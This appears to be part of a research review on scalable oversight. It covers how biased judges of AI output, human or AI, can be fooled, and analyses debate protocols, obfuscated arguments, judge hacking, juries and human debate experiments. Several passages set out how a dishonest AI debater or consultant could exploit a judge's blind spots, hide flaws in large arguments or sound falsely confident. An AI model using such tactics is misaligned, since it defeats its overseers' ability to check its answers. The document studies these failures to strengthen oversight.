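In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 179 people saw AI answers with explanations of different lengths and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model that wrote them, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version included the system's level of confidence but no reasons. The same questions appeared with all three versions, so differences in difficulty could not explain the results.

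People were least confident in answers with no reasons, more confident in answers with short explanations, and most confident in answers with long ones. Steyvers and colleagues also calculated the probability that a person would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Like d′, this measure does not depend on how confident people are overall. A person who was guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so longer explanations did not make people any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

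An overseer with this tendency would favour long justifications, as many people did in the rating studies. However, the long explanations also contained more reasoning, so length alone may not explain the effect. The models that wrote them, such as GPT-3.5, are also far weaker than current ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether people judge answers better when an explanation's wording matches the model's probabilities. The probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible answers predicted which answers were right much better than people did (about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people reading ordinary explanations). The researchers had varied how sure each explanation sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". When they selected only the cases in which the wording matched the probabilities, people's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones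 better. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a non-expert which other answer to choose. An overseer who only accepts or rejects answers might benefit more, as long as the system's wording matches its probabilities. That condition might fail if the system is rewarded for accepted answers, since it could learn to sound sure regardless.

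In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between how good explanations seem and how much they help, although their judges were AI models. The explanations described a program's forecasts of a household's electricity use. Explanations of this kind had earlier scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for quality, but they did not improve the judges' accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, estimating how far off a forecast was, the judges were correct 41.7% of the time with the underlying data alone and 39.2% with the explanation added.

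Lukassen and colleagues also report that explanations made the judges more confident, and that uninformative text had the same effect. In the forecasting task, however, adding the explanation to the full data raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance. More worryingly, the explanations seemed to make judges worse at noticing when forecasts based on abnormal data were unreliable, apparently by giving plausible reasons for the forecasts.

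### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Explanations do sometimes reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong answers. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against the benefit, and their experiments supported this. When the task was hard to do without an explanation, people used the explanations and relied less on wrong answers. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. When people could earn a bonus for doing the task properly, overreliance fell.

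The payments in the exam experiment show how little financial reason a judge may have to check an answer. The base pay was $3 for about 20 minutes, or 15 cents a minute. People who saw only the answer judged 53% of the answers correctly. Perfect checking would have raised that to 100% and earned them about 12 cents more per problem (0.47 × 25 cents). Checking was therefore worth the time only if it took less than a minute, and few people could check a hard physics problem that fast.

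An explanation makes an answer easy to check if it lets people confirm the answer with much less work than finding it. For instance, finding the way through a maze can take several minutes, but checking whether a line drawn through it crosses a wall takes only seconds. In the asthma case, however, even careful reading would not reveal that the records omit the treatment. Fok and Weld (2024) argue that explanations help people make better decisions only when they let people verify the answer, a view that Lim, Shin and Hong cite in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026).

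The fluency experiments suggest that easy reading makes a claim seem true, while Vasconcelos et al. found that explanations that are easier to understand help people avoid wrong answers. These findings can both be right, because the statements in the fluency experiments contained no reasoning to check. When an explanation contains a visible mistake, easy reading also helps people find it.

Lim and colleagues tested which way of laying out reasoning makes mistakes easiest to find. They planted one mistake, such as a wrong calculation, in some of GPT-5's solutions and asked 50 people to locate it. Each person saw one problem's solution in six formats, some with a mistake and some without. The table compares three of the formats. A false alarm means someone reported a mistake in a correct solution.

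| Format | Located the planted mistake | False alarms | Preferred it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

The most popular format was much worse than plain steps for finding mistakes. If developers trained a model on people's preferences between these formats, it could learn to write solutions that are harder to check. The result for false alarms is less certain because each percentage rests on roughly 25 judgments, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is about three judgments. The planted mistakes were also designed to be easy to locate, since each was in a single step, whereas an argument that goes wrong by leaving something out has no single wrong step to find.

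### Simple wrong answers against complex right ones

Most of these experiments compare an answer with an explanation to the same answer without one, or compare two formats. None was designed to test whether people prefer simple, wrong justifications to complex, right ones. The results of Palod and colleagues can at least fill the four cells, if we treat the summaries as simple and the full traces as complex:

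| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 66% | 51% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% |

People accepted right answers with full traces 24 percentage points more often than wrong answers with summaries (95% confidence interval about 11 to 37 points). If simplicity outweighed correctness, they would have accepted the wrong answers with summaries more often. People were also slightly more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when it came with the full trace.

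However, this comparison does not directly test whether people trust simple justifications more than correct complex ones. The summaries were shorter and probably easier to read than the traces, but they described the same reasoning, so they may not have involved fewer causes or steps. The right and wrong answers were also for different problems. The problems R1 got wrong may have looked harder, or R1 may have written less coherent reasoning for them.

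A direct test would also need wrong justifications as persuasive as those an overseer is likely to meet, and R1 had not learned to convince these particular judges. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which nearly 600 people judged news headlines with feedback from an AI system. The feedback was either accurate or deceptive, and came with or without explanations. The Lab lists amplified misinformation among the effects of deceptive explanations. A system trained on overseers' approval might produce similarly misleading explanations even if nobody instructed it to deceive.

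## What theory predicts when the judge makes systematic errors

A small invented model shows how quickly a modest bias in the judge could take over during training. Suppose a system answers hard questions in one of two ways. It can give a wrong answer with a simple justification, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, or a right answer with a complex one, which the judge accepts 50% of the time. At first it uses the wrong strategy on one question in ten. Each round of training multiplies a strategy's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. The odds of the wrong strategy therefore grow by 60/50, or 1.2, in every round:

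odds after n rounds = (1/9) × 1.2ⁿ

| Rounds of training | Answers that are wrong and simple | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 51% |
| 5 | 22% | 52% |
| 12 | 49.8% | 55% |
| 13 | 54% | 55% |
| 25 | 91% | 59% |

The probability of the wrong strategy rises above 50% in the 13th round. The acceptance rate rises from 51% to 59% while the share of right answers falls from 90% to 9%, so developers who watched only the acceptance rate would think the system was improving.

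Random errors don't have this effect. If a judge knows which answers are right but accidentally gives the opposite verdict 40% of the time, they accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The odds of the wrong strategy therefore shrink by a third in each round. Collecting more verdicts averages out random errors but doesn't remove a bias.

The model leaves out the possibility that judges might become wary of a pattern they keep seeing, and the penalty developers usually apply when a system moves far from its starting point. It also leaves out the possibility that the system could discover right answers with simple justifications, which a judge would probably accept most often. The acceptance rates are invented. At the rates in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, where right answers with full traces were accepted more often than wrong ones with summaries, the odds of the wrong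 strategy would shrink by about a third per round.

### Why a judge need not read the whole argument

Debate could help correct but complex answers by sparing the judge most of the complexity. Irving and colleagues argue that nobody has to read a long argument in full if an opponent can point to its weakest step. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers in a range. In a small case, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range in half and give counts for the two halves that add up to seven. At least one count has to be false, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks until a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

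| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge now has to decide only whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge has checked four additions and one number instead of 16 numbers. A range of a million numbers would need only about 20 splits. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have found no false count to dispute.

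Irving and colleagues put this in general terms. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if she can make a statement x such that, for every reply y that Bob could give, the judge still sides with her. Longer debates alternate in the same way:

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that ... the judge sides with Alice

"AI Safety via Debate" showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. A judge who checks a single system's proof can settle only problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

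In such a debate, the judge never weighs a short justification against a long one, so a preference for simplicity would have little effect. But the judge must accept that one refuted step can defeat a whole argument, and Irving and colleagues worry that people won't. If Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. The rule also needs to change for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, because losing one piece may not matter. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

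### Arguments too large to refute

Bob won the debate about primes because he always knew which of Alice's counts was false. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano drew attention to arguments in which an honest debater like Bob would not know which claim is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest debater cannot find the false one, even if both know there is one.

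For example, suppose Alice claims that a number thousands of digits long is prime. She divides its possible divisors into a million ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its divisors, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong. But to win, he must name a range that contains a divisor, and finding one could take more computing power than anyone has. Alice doesn't know where the divisors are either. If only one range contains a divisor, Bob's chance of guessing it is one in a million. The judge could settle this question by running the test, but most disputes have no such shortcut.

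In this case complexity hides an error, the reverse of the worry about simple justifications. A judge who sides with Alice whenever Bob can't find a flaw will reward wrong arguments for being large, while one who sides with Bob in those cases will reject large arguments that are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings, because it arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning it.

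### Debates that limit obfuscation

Researchers describe a protocol's guarantees using two terms from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. Completeness is the lowest probability that the judge accepts a true claim when its defender is honest. Soundness is the highest probability that the judge accepts a false claim, whatever its defender does. The share of right answers accepted (H) is at least the completeness, and the false acceptance rate (F) is at most the soundness.

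*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires completeness above 50% and soundness below 50%. It also requires that the honest debater be able to win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the judge need only a few human judgments, ideally a fixed number however large the problem. To achieve this, the protocol makes debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. For a computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works. The protocol therefore cannot handle an argument too large to write out.

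In prover-estimator debate, a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice (the prover) still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob (the estimator) now only gives the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

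In the example of the large number, Bob could say that each range has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a divisor. Across a million ranges, those estimates imply that about one contains a divisor, which contradicts Alice's claim. She can't beat him because she doesn't know which range his estimate is wrong about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover.

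But if the number had been prime, Bob could have given the same estimates and still won, because each would have been wrong by only one part in a million. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only if she can solve her subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. (A July 2026 revision redefined stability to correct an error in the first version of the proof.) Some correct arguments have no stable version that the prover can find, and the judge will reject them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind.

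### How much an argument depends on each step

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a way to calculate stability. Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of the 99 papers on the subject support it. If she says that 66 papers do and the assumption in fact lacks a majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be false examples. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing a lie. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single false example would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule one out.

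Under their protocol, Bob may object that an argument depends too much on individual subclaims, and if he is right Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that a formula supplies, and the debate moves on to that. The formula's measure of dependence, called fractional block sensitivity, is 4 for the claim about 66 papers, which matches Bob's one in four chance. If s is the limit on sensitivity and the debate goes through d levels of subclaims, then

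chance of catching a false claim ≥ 1/sᵈ

With a limit of 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Checking every subclaim instead would take 99³ (nearly a million) judgments.

The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question, not just on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it has access only to people's judgments and not to how they reach them.

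If every step in a chain is essential, the chain's sensitivity equals its number of steps. With a sensitivity limit of 4, a judge could accept a chain of three steps but would have to reject one of 100, even if every step were correct. Among such arguments, the protocol therefore favours structurally simple ones. A simple but wrong argument gains little from this, because Bob has only a few steps to sample from. A correct argument can be any length if it has enough redundant evidence that no single step is essential, but long mathematical proofs usually lack that redundancy.

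### When the last step is the one the judge gets wrong

These protocols reduce a large dispute to a small one and rely on the judge to settle it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal work on debate defines correctness by human judgment. If people consistently misjudge the final question, the proofs still hold, but they guarantee only that debate will produce the answer people would give. The final question may also be much harder than whether 15 is prime, such as how relevant one experiment is to a safety decision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that misjudging this relevance could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment.

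The judge's part can be very small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits, or yes-or-no digits, of a debate a judge must read. In the method they call cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs:

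bits to read = log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a computation of a million steps, that is about 23 bits. The number provably grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows exact rules. It leaves open how the number would change if the judge had to consult human values.

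Reading so little saves an overseer's time, but the whole verdict then depends on one small check. Suppose a judge always misjudges the same 1% of possible steps and is right about all the others. A liar who makes one argument, with its only flaw in a random place, will fool this judge 1% of the time. A liar who can choose among 200 such arguments, with their flaws in different places, has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of finding one whose flaw the judge can't see. Bob may point to that flaw, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. If the judge instead made random mistakes on 1% of steps, the liar would gain nothing by choosing among arguments.

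Irving and colleagues saw errors cluster like this in a small experiment. The judge was a neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. Debate made the judge more accurate overall, but the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on randomly chosen pixels were spread fairly widely. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show a dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

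Irving and colleagues discuss a human blind spot called belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. This could hurt an honest debater that needs a premise both AI systems accept but the judge doesn't. A preference for simple justifications could have the same effect at the last step of the debate, if the false claim there has a neat explanation and the true one needs a qualification. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes judge hacking as the default result of training with debate unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

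### Juries

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that juries could reduce this danger. Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper says it predicts that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias. The paper also stresses that good average performance is not enough, because a jury has to withstand the claims an adversary would choose.

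Majority voting amplifies whichever way most judges lean, so a shared bias can make a jury worse than a single judge. Suppose nine judges in the training model vote independently, and each accepts wrong, simple answers 60% of the time and right, complex ones 50% of the time. A majority will accept the wrong, simple answers 73% of the time and the right, complex ones still 50%. The odds of the wrong strategy then grow by a factor of 1.47 per round, passing even odds in the sixth round instead of the 13th, as with a single judge. If each judge accepted only 40% of the wrong answers, the majority would accept 27%.

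Judges may also make their mistakes on the same questions. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the error of a vote varies by chance:

variance = (1/K) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r]

Averaging the verdicts of nine judges reduces the variance to a ninth of one judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, but doesn't reduce it at all if their errors are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of about 0.44, nine judges reduce it only as much as two independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the same shrinkage, from nine to two, for AI judges.

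Voudouris and colleagues therefore favour diverse juries, whose members are less likely to share blind spots. To counter a bias towards simple justifications, a jury would include some judges who are impressed by detail, or who know the subject well enough not to be swayed by simplicity or detail. In a first test with AI judges, Carro and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy only in diverse panels, but the judges in those panels differed in both underlying model and assigned persona, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

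### When the overseer carries out the checks

An overseer usually faces one AI system, not two. Zhang and colleagues adapt the interactive proof to this situation, with a person who sometimes makes mistakes as the overseer. The AI system makes a claim, and the person asks for details that can be checked. The person rejects the claim if a check fails. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. Requests for clarification may suggest what to check next but add no evidence, so being easy to read doesn't help a justification get accepted unless it also passes checks.

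The weight of a passed check depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out properly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out properly. Then the highest probability that a false claim passes is

p = 1 − c(1 − q)

and each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/p. To keep the false acceptance rate at or below 5%, the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20. Suppose a proper check catches a false claim half the time and the person works properly 95% of the time. Then p is 0.525. Four passes give evidence of about 13 and five give about 25, so the review needs five checks. A false claim has at most a 4% chance of passing all five.

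A true claim also has to pass every check. If the AI system gives an adequate reply 99% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is (0.99 × 0.95)⁵, or about 74%, and each added check lowers it further. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples used stronger checks and aimed for at most 10% false acceptance and 20% false rejection. Reviews of two to 11 checks met both targets, but longer reviews rejected too many true claims. An overseer who keeps adding checks to complex justifications will eventually reject correct ones too often.

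Several small checks aren't always better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). The reviewer can multiply the matrices in full or run five quick random tests, each of which exposes a false product at least half the time. With the error rates the paper assumes, full multiplication would let through up to 6.2% of false products and the five tests up to 3.3%. If full multiplication were half as demanding, it would let through up to 3.4% but accept more true products than the tests.

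Random checks work poorly when a single error can make a claim false. The main example is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the conflict. Even a perfect reviewer would need 299 random checks to bring the false acceptance rate down to 5%, and would do better to check all 100 requirements once. Random checks have the same problem with a long argument that contains one false step.

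Systematic errors affect this model through c, which has to hold for whatever the AI system writes, including replies designed to exploit the reviewer's habits. An average over ordinary replies therefore isn't enough. Suppose the reviewer in the five-check example works properly 95% of the time on ordinary replies, but only 60% of the time when the system offers a neat, wrong reason for a step. Then p rises from 0.525 to 0.7, and the ceiling on false acceptance rises from 4% to 17%. Prover-verifier training, which rewards a system for answers that a weaker verifier can check, is one attempt to make such checks more reliable. To measure c for real overseers, researchers would have to test them on replies written to mislead. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used AI models in both roles, so they don't provide a value of c for people.

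## Debate and consultancy experiments with human judges

In theoretical analyses of debate, the judge has to settle only one small disputed step. In experiments with people, judges read the whole exchange and then choose an answer, so a preference for simple arguments, or for long ones, can affect how they weigh every turn of the debate.

### Stories the judge cannot read

In the first two experiments, published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people short debates about hard reading-comprehension questions. Each side had one turn in one experiment and two in the other. The debates did not help people answer the questions. Carro and colleagues describe these as debates without full access to the information, and contrast them with later ones in which the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

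Michael and colleagues ran debates with human judges in 2023. The debaters read a science-fiction story about 28,000 characters long, while the judge saw only a question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong with only 45 seconds to look at the story but everyone got right with unlimited time, and they left out questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle.

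Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were 68% as long. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six belonged to the research team, so they had more practice at weighing arguments than most overseers would.

Judges decided when to stop, and a leaderboard ranked them by their average score:

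score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who is 80% sure, and is right 80% of the time when that sure, scores −0.72 on average before the deduction of 0.05 per round. A judge who is 90% sure, and right 90% of the time, averages −0.47. If one more round would take the judge from 80% to 90%, it would therefore raise the average score by 0.25, which is five times the deduction. Even so, in a third of the wrong verdicts on debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. Stopping early could help a simple, wrong argument if the correct reply takes longer to explain.

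Debate was no better than consultancy when GPT-4 played the debaters. Michael and colleagues suspect this was because the model was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. In the debates between people, 46% of wrong verdicts came after the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which should happen less often as debaters improve. In consultancy, 52% came after the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which should happen more often as consultants improve.

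### How judges went wrong

AI debaters did better in a larger experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The researchers used similar stories and verified quotations, but made the debaters more persuasive by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They chose 21 human judges from 30 candidates, based on how much the candidates agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Both debate and consultancy transcripts had a 900-word limit.

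Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

Khan and colleagues then read every transcript that led to a wrong verdict, along with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. Judges erred in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, 161 times in all. Going by the published percentages, about 57 of these mistakes were in debates and 104 in consultancies. The table gives the main causes. A mistake could have more than one cause, so the figures add up to more than the total.

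| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share of mistakes in debates | Approximate number, out of 57 | Share of mistakes in consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater chose poor quotations | 67% | 38 | 13% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent adequately | 26% | 15 | – |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 15 | 5% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% | 14 | 11% |
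| Right answer needed large inferences or guesses | 14% | 8 | 4% |
| Debate was hard to follow | 9% | 5 | 1% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | – | 74% |

Between 8 and 13 of the 57 mistakes therefore involved confusing debates or answers that needed large inferences, depending on how often the two occurred together. Answers that were hard to show with quotations belong in the same group, because a judge can't verify them at a glance. Including them raises the total to between 15 and 28 mistakes, or roughly a quarter to a half. A complex right answer can evidently lose a debate, but the honest debater's poor choice of evidence was more common than any of these three problems.

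These counts don't show how likely complex right answers are to lose, because the researchers analysed only the judges' mistakes. Eight mistakes would be an error rate of 50% if 16 debates had required large inferences, but only 5% if 160 had. The wrong answers that won these debates also may not have been simple.

In an earlier round, Khan and colleagues had also tested arguments of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words. Across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%. Both sides always had the same word limit, so these results can't show whether a long argument beats a short one. Of the 16 judges who gave feedback, nine said longer arguments were easier to judge and six said length made no difference. Thirteen said they relied mostly on quotations.

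### Judges who begin with a false belief

In 2025, Rahman and colleagues studied debates about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already have opinions, unlike stories they know nothing about. They compared judges who held mainstream beliefs with judges who were sceptical of those beliefs. Carro and colleagues report that human judges improved less in that study than in theirs, although the judges in theirs started out less accurate.

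Carro and colleagues used ten less familiar scientific and technological subjects. Participants first stated their general belief about the subject, such as whether humans have developed supersonic aircraft, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief. Participants then chose between two specific statements. In one case, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

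Each person then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers wrote the true and false statements to be similarly detailed and about the same length. The table gives the results in numbers of people, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
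|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% to 68% | 57% to 73% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. They cite significance tests that compare each group with itself, before and after, but showing that debate is better than consultancy requires comparing the groups with each other. Afterwards, the debate group was 8.9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 24 points. The change in accuracy was 18.8 points higher in the debate group (about 2 to 36), but that group had started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

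How people changed their answers is better evidence that debate helped. People who read a debate were over three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. People who questioned a consultant abandoned right and wrong answers about equally often, as we would expect if they tended to follow a consultant who was right half the time. The consultancy group also gained more confidence than the debate group without becoming more accurate.

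Even with debate, judges' final accuracy was not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing (confidence interval about 47% to 68%). Among those who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong statement. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is also not reliably better than guessing.

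### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals, since a jury of diverse judges might in theory resist dishonest debaters. For the voting results, they took people who had already read the same debate separately, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

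Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, 190 of 324 people, or 59%, were right after the debate. If three such people vote independently, the chance that at least two are right is

3 × 0.59² − 2 × 0.59³ ≈ 0.63

This is close to the observed 62.5%. Weighting by confidence then added two more correct groups out of 72, which could easily be chance.

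Weighted voting helped mainly when most of a group's members had started with a true general belief. Of these groups, 86% reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of individuals who had started with a true belief. When most members had started with a false belief, 44% of groups reached the right answer, the same rate as for individuals who had started with one. This fits the theory of juries, which predicts that voting does little to correct an error most of the group shares.

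Voting improved accuracy more in Khan and colleagues' study because individual judges were usually right. Combining up to six verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

In two experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussing a debate made people more confident but did not clearly improve their accuracy. In one, people who had read the same debate talked about it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In the other, each person discussed the debate with two AI models. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, and confidence rose from 71% to 76%.

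### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, all of them weaker than the best models now available. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 85% before the debates and 79% after, although this drop could be due to chance. Consultancy lowered its accuracy from 84% to 77%. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% with debate, while three other large models showed no reliable change. All three small open models became less accurate, but the drop was statistically clear only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72% to 48%. The order of the arguments had a large effect on some small models. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 83% of debates when the correct argument came first and 42% when it came second.

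The large models could already answer most of the questions, so the researchers also instructed the AI judges to adopt a true or a false belief about each subject. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever belief it had been told to hold. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. Debate made some other models more accurate when they started with false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 4% to 20%.

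Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones, but their evidence comes from AI judges. They had panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate. In the panels of three, outnumbered judges who had been assigned a true belief gave up a correct answer in 25.8% of cases, while outnumbered judges who had been assigned a false belief adopted the correct answer in 17.7%. That difference was not statistically significant, and it reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. The human judges were much more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones after a debate. The AI panel result also isn't evidence about simplicity, because the competing statements were similar in length and detail.

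### Longer and more technical arguments

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues tested whether the way a debater argues can change the verdict when the evidence stays the same. For each of four detective stories, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The 369 human judges had not read the stories. Each read one debate, said who was guilty, and could earn an extra 50 cents for being right.

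Four of the 68 debates were unaltered. In the other 64, the researchers changed one side's argument by making it longer, filling it with professional-sounding jargon, repeatedly returning to an opening point, or using flawed logic. Half of the changes helped the side accusing the culprit, and half helped the side accusing the innocent suspect.

Judges moved towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The calculation is simple. Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when its argument was the altered one, and 49.7% of the time when the other side's was:

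(66.9 − 49.7) / 2 = 8.6

In the unaltered debates, 70.8% of judges chose the side that spoke first, more than when the researchers had altered that side's argument. The changes therefore seem to have helped only the second speaker. But just 72 people read an unaltered debate, so that figure is imprecise, and the changes may have helped the first speaker too.

Overall accuracy was about 51% whether or not the arguments were altered, because the changes helped the right side as often as the wrong one. These effects would not cancel out in training if debaters with wrong answers used such techniques more than debaters with right ones.

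Two of the changes made arguments look more complex. Longer arguments gained an estimated 11.1 points (−0.8 to 22.3) and arguments with jargon gained 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8). None of the four changes had a statistically significant effect on its own. The average for length and jargon is about nine points, with a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 if we treat the two estimates as independent. We calculated this after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the main finding. The direction of the effect fits the experiments on jargon and the studies in which people gave higher ratings to explanations with more causes.

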